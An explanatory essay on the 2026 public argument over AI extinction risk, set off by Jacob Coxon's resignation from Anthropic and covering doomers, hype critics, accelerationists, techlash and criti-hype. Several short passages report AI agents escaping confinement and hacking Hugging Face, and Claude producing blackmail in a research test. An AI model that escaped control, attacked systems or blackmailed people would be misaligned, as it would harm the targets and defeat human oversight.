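# Doomers and hype merchants: the public quarrel over AI risk

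## Who are the "doomers" and the "hype merchants"?

Since 2023, researchers, executives, journalists and politicians have argued in public over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Much of the argument is about the people making it. Critics call those who warn of catastrophe doomers, cultists, grifters and salesmen, while those who dismiss the warnings are called deniers and shills. Accusations of hype go in both directions, because a person can exaggerate a technology's power by promising that it will cure every disease or by warning that it will kill everyone. The quarrel drew one of its largest audiences in September 2026, when a young researcher left his job.

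On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He complained that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the work fake.

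The first post had 159 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Three days later, in *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the thread at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's much-discussed resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read it. Still, CNN and Fox News both had Coxon on air within two days.

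People also disputed how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, since his critics took it as a measure of how much he could know. Coxon said only that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report of "about six weeks (or at most a few months)" at Anthropic. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, said five months at most and called him an entry-level employee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, thought it absurd to call someone entry-level after over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also complained of "lies" about Coxon's time at Anthropic and suspected they came from a faulty AI-generated profile. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that Coxon had moved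 from OpenAI earlier in 2026, so he was at Anthropic for at most about eight months. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly, so he is a weaker source on it than on OpenAI. This matters less for his main claim, about what the people building AI believe, because a senior colleague backed him within a day.

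### Three kinds of reply

That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct", he wrote, and he estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Newton counted another 41 million views for the reply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and, as paddo noted, published a plan to keep building.

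Coxon and Hubinger are safety advocates who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its development needs limits. They say companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and may get there sooner than expected by using AI to improve AI. Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything", transform whole fields overnight and acquire real power and resources. They say nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue its makers' goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and Hubinger conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving it at the level of superintelligence. The advocates fear that a system stronger than its makers and with different goals could kill them. In their view, each company carries on because it expects a less careful rival to get there first if it stops. Hubinger considers the risk from present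 models low and is worried about future ones.

A second group thought all this sounded like advertising. Tenbarge, a journalist who covers online culture, called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In his view, the fantasy also distracts from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation, lost work, copying without consent and the local effects of data centres. Many AI ethics researchers, the scholars and campaigners who concentrate on such harms, share that distrust. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team after pointing out the risks of ever-larger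 language models. Duran (2026) introduced an interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. The two sides also disagree about probability. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), safety advocates generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Anyone who takes the second view needs another explanation for why intelligent people keep giving the warning, and money is the obvious candidate.

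Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection AI, argued that the way to deal with society's problems is to "accelerate" technology, not slow it down. The accelerationists' allies in the Trump administration favor a similar policy because of competition with China. Asked whether he had any concerns that AI could lead to extinction, Trump said "No, I don't have any". He was concerned about losing to China, over which he thought the United States had a lead of about a year. International Business Times' *Trump Says He Has No AI Extinction Concerns* (2026) pairs his comments with a remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, made on the day Coxon resigned, that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Bessent's argument, unlike Hoffman's, depends on China refusing to stop. Coxon disagreed with Bessent about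 this, writing that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination, though he doubted that the world was on track for it.

### People who fit two camps, or none

Marcus told his readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He holds that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, since investors "toss in billions more" with every alarm. Both positions align him with the critics of hype, but he also defended Coxon against attacks on his character, valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the companies think, agreed with its charge of hubris, and wrote that AI poses many real risks.

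The conservative Daily Wire called the resignation an "op" to win regulation that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. The same article said that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously, and that letting trillion-dollar AI companies do as they like is "not a wise path". The article and Marcus have little else in common, but both object that Coxon never explained how an AI gets from breaking into computers to killing every human being. That is a fair description of the thread, in which Coxon states a belief and argues for a policy without setting out a mechanism.

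Two left-wing American magazines took opposite sides. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on 14 September, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Seymour's opposing piece appeared in Jacobin on the 16th. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepted half of each position. He wrote that AI companies "make for flawed messengers" who can reasonably be accused of marketing and worse, but that people should still take their warnings seriously.

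Anthropic is the hardest company to place in one camp, because critics often have it in mind both when they speak of doomers and when they speak of hype merchants. In 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times called it "the white-hot center of AI doomerism". By September 2026 it was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the labels mean

Most of these names come from opponents. Headline writers have adopted some too, as in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

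| Label | Meaning | Who uses it, and of whom | Do those people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer, doomsayer | A usually dismissive name for a safety advocate | Marcus, of Coxon and others who predict extinction; The Information, of Coxon | They generally speak of "AI safety" or "alignment" |
| Hype merchant | Someone who exaggerates what a technology can do, or how soon | Critics such as Tenbarge make the charge against AI companies and staff who give warnings | No. Coxon denied in advance that his warning was marketing |
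| Denier | Someone who refuses to admit a danger | Futrelle, of people who dismiss AI risk | Critics such as Marcus say that they reject one scenario and take other risks seriously |
| AI ethics researcher | A scholar or campaigner who concentrates on present harms | People in the field, and most others | Widely, though Bristow and colleagues find "ethics" misleading, since the other side has moral theories too |
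| Accelerationist | Someone who wants AI fast and with few restrictions | Supporters, often as "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), and opponents | Many do. Trump and Bessent talk about China instead |
| Effective altruist | A member of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI safety work | Members, of themselves; critics, of safety advocates in general | Members do, but only some safety advocates belong |

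Other terms in the argument are as contested as the names. For safety advocates, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bristow and colleagues found ethics researchers using the phrase more broadly, for dangers to the existence of particular people or communities, so two speakers can agree that AI poses an existential risk and mean different things. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Hubinger, for example, puts it at more than 10% within ten years. Critics of many kinds call such numbers subjective and unscientific, and some safety advocates have asked their colleagues to drop the term.

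Other terms allege particular conduct. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a technology. By 2026 writers also applied it to companies' warnings about their own products. Safety advocates consider the term an insult used in place of an argument. "Regulatory capture" occurs when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain, for example by shutting out their competitors.

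"Techlash" and "moral panic" are names for the public's reaction. "Techlash" originally meant the public and political backlash against large technology companies in the late 2010s, and commentators have since extended it to AI. "Moral panic" is a sociological term for public alarm, spread by the media and campaigners, that is out of proportion to the threat, so people seldom use it for their own alarm.

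### From the open letters to September 2026

The camps were visible by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. Researchers working on present harms objected that the letter overemphasized speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading labs, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The US government moved away from this caution in 2025. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.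 By early September 2026, pressure for caution had grown again. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their confinement and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning about self-improving AI. Coxon's thread followed, and on 10 September news broke that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

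Newton took Hawley's involvement as a sign that the concern is bipartisan. But The Daily Wire cited a count of two governors, seven senators and thirteen representatives who answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, and only three of the 22 were Republicans.

### Two attempts at a map

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear extinction and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible. The reformers fight racist policing tools, sexist hiring software and underpaid data work. The warriors speak of national security and competition with China, some out of conviction and some for profit. Schneier and Sanders suggested telling the groups apart by their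 vocabulary, since one says "safety", another "ethics" or "integrity", and the third "security". They thought the real contest was over power and resources.

The third faction was a useful addition, and Trump's and Bessent's remarks three years later fit it closely. It is also the loosest of the three. It groups Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom the essay describes as pushing for rules that would burden start-ups, with investors who were fighting such rules. Schneier and Sanders were not neutral either, since they said they agreed with the reformers and called the doomsayers' position a misguided bet with the future.

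Bristow and colleagues challenged the two-sided version of the debate, "Ethics" against "Alignment". They described each stereotype, listed each side's complaints about the other, and then showed how poorly real people match the stereotypes. People disagree about many separate questions, such as whether recent progress is a real step change, whether the companies' power is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous, and a person's view on one does not settle their view on the others. Besides the two famous camps, they listed e/acc, its more cautious variant d/acc (which favours speeding up defensive technologies), open-source developers, venture capitalists, regulators, security professionals and people outside the rich countries. The divide between political left and right cuts across all of these groups.

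Dividing the debate into two camps, Ethics and Alignment, hides agreement as well as variety. According to the paper, both stereotyped camps think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, blame competitive pressure, and support many of the same policy proposals. The division leaves out the accelerationists, who reject most of those proposals. It also confuses whether the danger of extinction is real with who profits from talk of it. The paper argues that such talk helps AI companies with publicity, recruitment, investment and friendly regulation, whether or not the danger is real. Someone can therefore believe Hubinger and still think that Seymour has a point about who profits.

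Neither map gives the number of people who hold each position. Schneier and Sanders admitted they had no count even of the reformers. Bristow and colleagues worked from published arguments and social media posts, some of which they left out of their reference list because the subject was so sensitive. They believe most researchers would welcome a truce, but this is an impression, though they formed it after taking comments from people in both camps.

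## Is the reaction against AI a new "techlash"?

Hostility to AI extends well beyond the researchers and executives who argue about extinction, and some commentators compare it with the turn against Facebook, Google and other large technology companies after 2016. The comparison often implies that journalists and campaigners have redirected the same alarm at AI and are exaggerating again.

### How the first techlash began

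In November 2013 Adrian Wooldridge of The Economist warned of a "coming tech-lash". According to Zimmer's column *Techlash* (2019), Oxford Dictionaries identified this as the first known use of the word. Wooldridge predicted a backlash against the excesses of the industry's newly rich, as Tennant (2014) reported in *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*. The Living Library's *Techlash* quotes his forecast that they would "join bankers and oilmen in public demonology". By 2018, when Oxford shortlisted "techlash" as a word of the year, people used it for anger at tech companies' power and at their products' effects on privacy and elections.

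Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had worked in technology PR and then in technology journalism, wrote a history of the change, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021). In October 2016 she had proposed a study of how promotional technology reporting was. The coverage of 2017 was the opposite of what she expected, as she recalled in Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* (2021), so she studied the reversal instead. For the book, she ran 253,462 news articles and blog posts through a media-monitoring tool to find when coverage of each company peaked. She also analysed 130 company statements and interviewed 13 journalists and five PR professionals. In a typical earlier year, she explained in Emerald Publishing's *Understanding the Techlash era*, a 2022 interview, coverage peaked with product launches, whereas in 2017 it peaked with scandals. Reporters had written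 about fines and privacy failures in earlier years too, but those stories drew much less attention.

All of Weiss-Blatt's interviewees traced the change, in one way or another, to Donald Trump's election and the role of social media in it. Her data suggested a wider set of causes, including hate speech, data breaches and sexual harassment. The companies made things worse with near-identical replies, saying that they had meant well, that bad actors had misused the platform, and that they were sorry and needed to do better. She describes the episode as a pendulum swing from excessive praise to excessive criticism, after decades in which reporters had treated founders as rock stars.

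Much of that criticism was accurate. USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR* notes, for example, that Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected three billion accounts and that Apple admitted slowing down older iPhones. Weiss-Blatt complained that the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma* exaggerated so much that viewers could easily dismiss claims that were "extremely important", but she never called the techlash itself baseless. So the reaction against AI could be a second techlash and still be largely right.

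It is less clear that the public shared the anger. Weiss-Blatt thought that the media and politicians, more than users, were behind most of the backlash. Facebook still claimed two billion users after the scandals. In *The Techlash That Never Happened*, the investor Torenberg cites polls that ranked technology among the better-liked industries. But Columbia Journalism Review cited survey data showing wide support, across ages and political views, for tougher antitrust regulation of the big technology companies. In a CB Insights poll, 59% of respondents picked Facebook as the company that people would one day judge a net negative for society. These results are compatible, since people can enjoy a product and still want the government to restrain its maker.

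Commentators also disagreed about when the techlash ended. RealClearPolicy's *COVID-19 Killed the 'Techlash'* (2020) reported that more than 600 news articles had used the word in 2019, and argued that the pandemic had ended the backlash. Weiss-Blatt saw only a short "second honeymoon" during the first lockdowns. By 2022 she thought the backlash was growing, and she predicted that reporters would look at every new technology through a "Techlash filter".

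### The same frame, applied to AI

ChatGPT appeared that November, and within a year Weiss-Blatt was writing about an "AI panic". Part of her case is that some of the campaigners are the same. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari warned about social media before they warned about AI. But this explains only a small part of the alarm. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt herself attributes most of it to effective altruism and to the rationalists, an online movement devoted to better reasoning. One of the rationalists' leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, 13 years before Wooldridge's article. (Who pays for these groups is a separate dispute.)

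Her evidence on media incentives is better. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. Editors therefore have a reason to commission more warnings about AI, whether or not the warnings are true.

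Weiss-Blatt also finds the panic over AI "so much more extreme" than the one over social media, and she asked technology journalists why. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed science fiction, which has primed everyone to expect machines to take over. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said that AI could act for itself and grow exponentially, which makes it a different kind of technology. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that the long-term worries build on real short-term ones. Only Edwards's answer suggests that people are overreacting, since Hutson and Hao were saying that AI gives people more to worry about.

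She made this complaint most sharply about a film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, one of its two directors, is about to become a father and asks prominent people whether AI will ruin his child's future. The producers chose the subject after watching a presentation by Harris, who told the Associated Press he hoped the film would do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* had done for social media. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accused the film of presenting two sides as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She objected that it set Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also objected that viewers never learn what drastic measures some interviewees support. Yudkowsky has written that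 governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a 20-year pause.

Weiss-Blatt's point about omissions is fair, and so is one of her corrections. An interviewee tells Roher that Anthropic's Claude learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own", but the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to produce that behavior. Another correction is only partly right. Leahy says in the film that the law regulates selling a sandwich more than developing AI, and Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer-protection, civil-rights and other laws already apply to AI. They do, but most of them govern how companies use AI rather than how they develop it. Her charge of false balance is the weakest part of the review, because it requires proof that the evidence is one-sided and she mostly compares credentials.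 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose credentials are as good as Li's, have both warned of extinction.

### What separates a panic from a justified alarm

The word "panic" draws on a 1970s theory by the British sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the outcry over mods and rockers, two youth subcultures, and called it a moral panic. In his account, a person, group or event comes to stand for a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Sometimes the panic is then forgotten, but it can also lead to lasting changes in the law. Sociologists call the targets "folk devils". They are typically people on the margins of society, and blaming them draws attention away from deeper failures.

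Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, adapted the idea to technology. His 2013 paper, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Dime novels, comic books and video games all provoked one. In his account, people first demonize the technology and then try to control it, driven by threat inflation. Following two political scientists, he defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to raise concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Thierer was arguing against precautionary regulation of the internet, so the concept served one side of a policy dispute from the start. He also counted cybersecurity among the inflated threats. The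 Yahoo breach that same year was enormous, but it was not the "digital Pearl Harbor" he criticized others for invoking.

These accounts yield five tests, and AI does not do equally well on all of them.

AI easily meets the criterion of stereotyped coverage, at least for 2023. That June, Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, and a British tabloid warned of evil superhuman robots rising up "like The Terminator".

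The bishops and politicians in Cohen's study condemned the mods from outside the group. Some of the most quoted warnings about AI come from people who build it, such as Sam Altman, who described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) calls this an inversion of the classic panic. It could mean that the alarm is a kind of advertising, or that insiders know something the public doesn't, and the theory gives us no way to tell which.

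A technopanic usually has a folk devil, a group blamed as a threat to society, and the extinction warnings fit this pattern badly. Thierer quotes the media scholar Alice Marwick, who found in a study of fears about MySpace that people in a technopanic treat young people's habits as a sickness and try to regulate their behavior. Safety advocates instead want to restrain people who run some of the most valuable companies in the world. The outcry over students who cheat with ChatGPT is much closer to the pattern, and Luccioni and LaCroix note that some universities punish students for using tools the universities themselves promote.

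**Demands for control.** The reaction against AI meets this criterion too. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes, a 2023 appeal called for a six-month pause, and the journalist Michael Cuenco proposed an indefinite ban.

A justified alarm could pass all four of these tests. In the foreword to Weiss-Blatt's book, PR executive Fred Cook lists industries that lost public favor, among them video games and tobacco. Both faced hostile coverage, expert warnings and calls for new laws. Video games have since become a legitimate sport, while tobacco is still in disgrace because smoking kills people.

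**Disproportion** is the test that separates tobacco from video games, and it requires an estimate of the danger that does not come from the people raising the alarm. For video games, Thierer could point to falling rates of youth murder and assault. Nobody has comparable data for human extinction, so past data cannot settle the disagreement between Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and the ethics researchers who dismiss the danger. Anyone who calls the warnings a panic has already decided that Hubinger is wrong. James Lewis is open about having decided in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*: "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not." His evidence is a list of predicted catastrophes that never arrived, such as mass famine and overpopulation. The list is a good reason for caution about any new prophecy, but no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction,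 because nobody would be left to compile it. Lewis's list also includes a forecast that a pandemic would kill tens of millions, which he counts as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed seven million.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, tried to identify panic by its style. Their signs are quasi-religious language, allusions to films like *The Terminator* combined with sympathy for violence, calls for sweeping control, and silence about trade-offs. They concede that calling the reaction a panic does not make AI harmless and that many critics argue levelheadedly. Some of their examples of extreme rhetoric fit the signs, but others do not. They quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who rejects the film version by saying that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it had become competent, not because it had "turned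 evil or conscious". They also quote Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety on how competition might favor selfish AI systems, an argument about selection pressure that a reader would have to answer on its merits.

It is easier to judge whether fears about present harms are proportionate, and the answer varies even among fears about data centres. In her review of *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt contested a claim that data centres could leave people without drinking water. In Arizona's dry Maricopa County, they used about 905 million gallons in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion, so fears about water there look inflated. Fears about air pollution have a firmer basis. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powered its Colossus 1 data centre with on-site gas turbines, and people who objected to the fumes protested and took legal action.

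### What the news coverage contains

Most AI news before ChatGPT was positive, which suggests the media had not been whipping up a panic for years. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the research in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). A 2018 study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

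Nielsen acknowledged that most of this work predates generative AI. The early evidence from after ChatGPT looks different. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI, and many warned of "impending dangers". The other 87% were not necessarily about extinction. Stories from ChatGPT's first months dealt with cheating and copyright, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that coverage shifted only in February 2023, when the New York Times published a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than their articles.

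Larger samples show a broader conversation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, along with 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It mapped ideas and did not score articles as positive or negative. It found three main debates, about how people build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, which includes whether to slow it down or speed it up. An earlier study it cites, of 30 years of New York Times coverage, found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside hope for its benefits in fields such as healthcare. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles devoted to each type of risk differed significantly between countries for every type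 except privacy and security.

The studies support Weiss-Blatt's description of AI coverage as a pendulum better than her description of it as a panic. Coverage was flattering for years and then turned darker, much as reporting on Facebook had, but it did not stay dark. In her Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt wrote that over the previous year the mood had moved from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity.

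### What the public objects to

In 2026 the mood turned again, and this time much of the protest came from outside the press. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter on AI in museums, notes that by May many news outlets were reporting a public "backlash". Luccioni and LaCroix write that by November opposition to data centres had become one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections, and polls showed that a majority of Americans opposed building more. New York, San Francisco and Thailand, among others, had temporarily halted construction. At graduation ceremonies, students booed speakers who mentioned AI.

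Work is another grievance. American employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. In one study of visual artists that year, 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, though artists have more to lose than most people. Others object that nobody asked whether they wanted AI. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, reports a King's College London survey in which 70% of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. This measures exposure more than dislike, since people may not mind something they can't avoid. But Devlin, who leads the institute behind the survey, also found resistance among the British public to how quickly companies are imposing chatbots and similar products on them.

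These surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so they cannot show when concern began to rise or whether people worry more about extinction or jobs. The order of events is more informative. Headlines about extinction multiplied in the spring of 2023, while the moratoriums and election fights came three years later, during a rush to build data centres. If frightening headlines were the main cause, the protests would probably have come sooner and focused less on electricity and water. Fear of extinction is present too, and some protesters carry pictures of killer robots. But the resentment of 2026 has more local and practical causes than media panic can explain. It also involves ordinary people more directly than the techlash did, when the loudest critics were reporters and politicians.

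### One word for many things

Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix think the protesters have real grievances but are helping the companies. They argue that "AI" covers chatbots, weather models, surveillance cameras, data centres and a superintelligence that does not exist, and that protesting against all of these at once treats them as a single powerful agent, which is how the companies like to present AI. They also think this hides the people responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they say, talk of "rogue" AI made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine.

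Their best example is about the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, and that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But his argument works only if listeners confuse two kinds of AI. The programs that help most with climate research are mainly small predictive models, while companies are building the data centres for large language models, which use far more energy and have shown little value for such work.

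Luccioni and LaCroix go further than this evidence allows when they say that laws meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word has no single referent. Governments do define it differently: South Korea's law refers to human cognitive abilities, and the European Union's emphasizes autonomy. But "vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and traffic law has different rules for each. They also don't measure whether protest makes the companies stronger. Some protest is certainly confused. Vandals in Montréal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, which is a research institute. But residents who campaign against a particular data centre know what they oppose, and the companies cannot build where those residents have won a moratorium.

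## Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch?

Luccioni and LaCroix complain that protesters flatter the AI companies by treating AI as one all-powerful thing. They are applying an older idea, "criti-hype", from Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. In Jacobin, Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition of the term as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

### From critics to executives

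Vinsel objected to critics who believe a company's boasts and then condemn the company for what it boasts about. In *The Social Dilemma*, for example, Tristan Harris says that two billion people will have thoughts they didn't intend to have, because of decisions by social media designers. Vinsel pointed out that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this, as Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. A critic who credits Facebook with mind control helps the company, because advertisers would pay for mind control. The journalist Joseph Bernstein made the same point about the alarm over disinformation, which he thought supported "Facebook's sales pitch".

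Weiss-Blatt applied the argument to OpenAI in the spring of 2023. Sam Altman had been telling interviewers that people should be happy that "we are a little bit scared of this", and had written that the transition to superintelligence was perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history. She concluded that the fear was part of the marketing. She also quoted Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who thought OpenAI didn't need to worry about scaring off customers because it was selling "fearsome power". Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast episode titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

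By October 2026 the definition of criti-hype had changed too. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, describes it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel's definition requires no motive, since an honest but mistaken critic of Facebook can still be useful to the company. In Jones's definition the speaker is promoting something, so calling a warning criti-hype now implies that the speaker is acting in bad faith.

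### How fear is supposed to sell

Critics argue that a company gains when it frightens people about its product, because a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. Some add that this is why companies issue the warnings, while others leave the motive open.

Danger doesn't normally help to sell things. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford would lose buyers, because catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful. But an AI that can carry out long, difficult tasks without help is both more valuable to an employer and more dangerous if it goes wrong, so a warning about its abilities can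 double as an advertisement. The unsolved alignment problem, which safety advocates also warn about, is instead a defect like Ford's fires, and it is hard to see why a business would pay more for software that might disobey it.

Whether warnings of extinction work as a sales pitch also depends on the audience. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reports that the commercials promoted entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and he mentions advertisements in which AI organizes a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach ordinary customers. Serazio's argument that the warnings help sell AI works better for investors. AI companies spend enormous sums on a business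 model that is still speculative, and he asks what could justify that spending if not the most powerful technology in history.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the speaker benefits from the warning. Whether the danger is real is a separate question, as Bristow and colleagues noted, and so is whether the speaker is sincere. People can profit from a warning whether or not it is true and whether or not they believe it. Much of the confusion in the 2026 quarrel comes from people who answer one of these questions and think they have answered the others.

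### Liars, believers and lucky beneficiaries

Kat Tenbarge comes closest to alleging deceit. The subtitle of her newsletter on Coxon refers to "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", which implies planning, and she writes that the industry's attempts to influence regulation are "based on literally nothing". Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly charges that the industry uses the threat to misdirect opposition and regulation. Neither alleges that Coxon in particular was lying, but in both accounts somebody is deliberately using the public's fear.

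Richard Seymour's headline calls the warnings an "aggressive sales pitch", but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the belief itself encourages investment, because if AI might kill everyone, careful people had better build it before careless people do. He also argues that the belief is false, which many people who call the warnings marketing don't do. In his view a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and researchers who say it has goals mistake a convenient description for an account of real causes. This is a serious objection to some of the language that safety advocates use, but it doesn't remove the danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was the same whether their goals were real or only a convenient description.

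In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the deception began earlier, when Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men who make technologies that nobody else can comprehend. Silicon Valley did this so successfully, he writes, that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. That is a fair criticism of the coverage and a reason to look for experts outside the companies.

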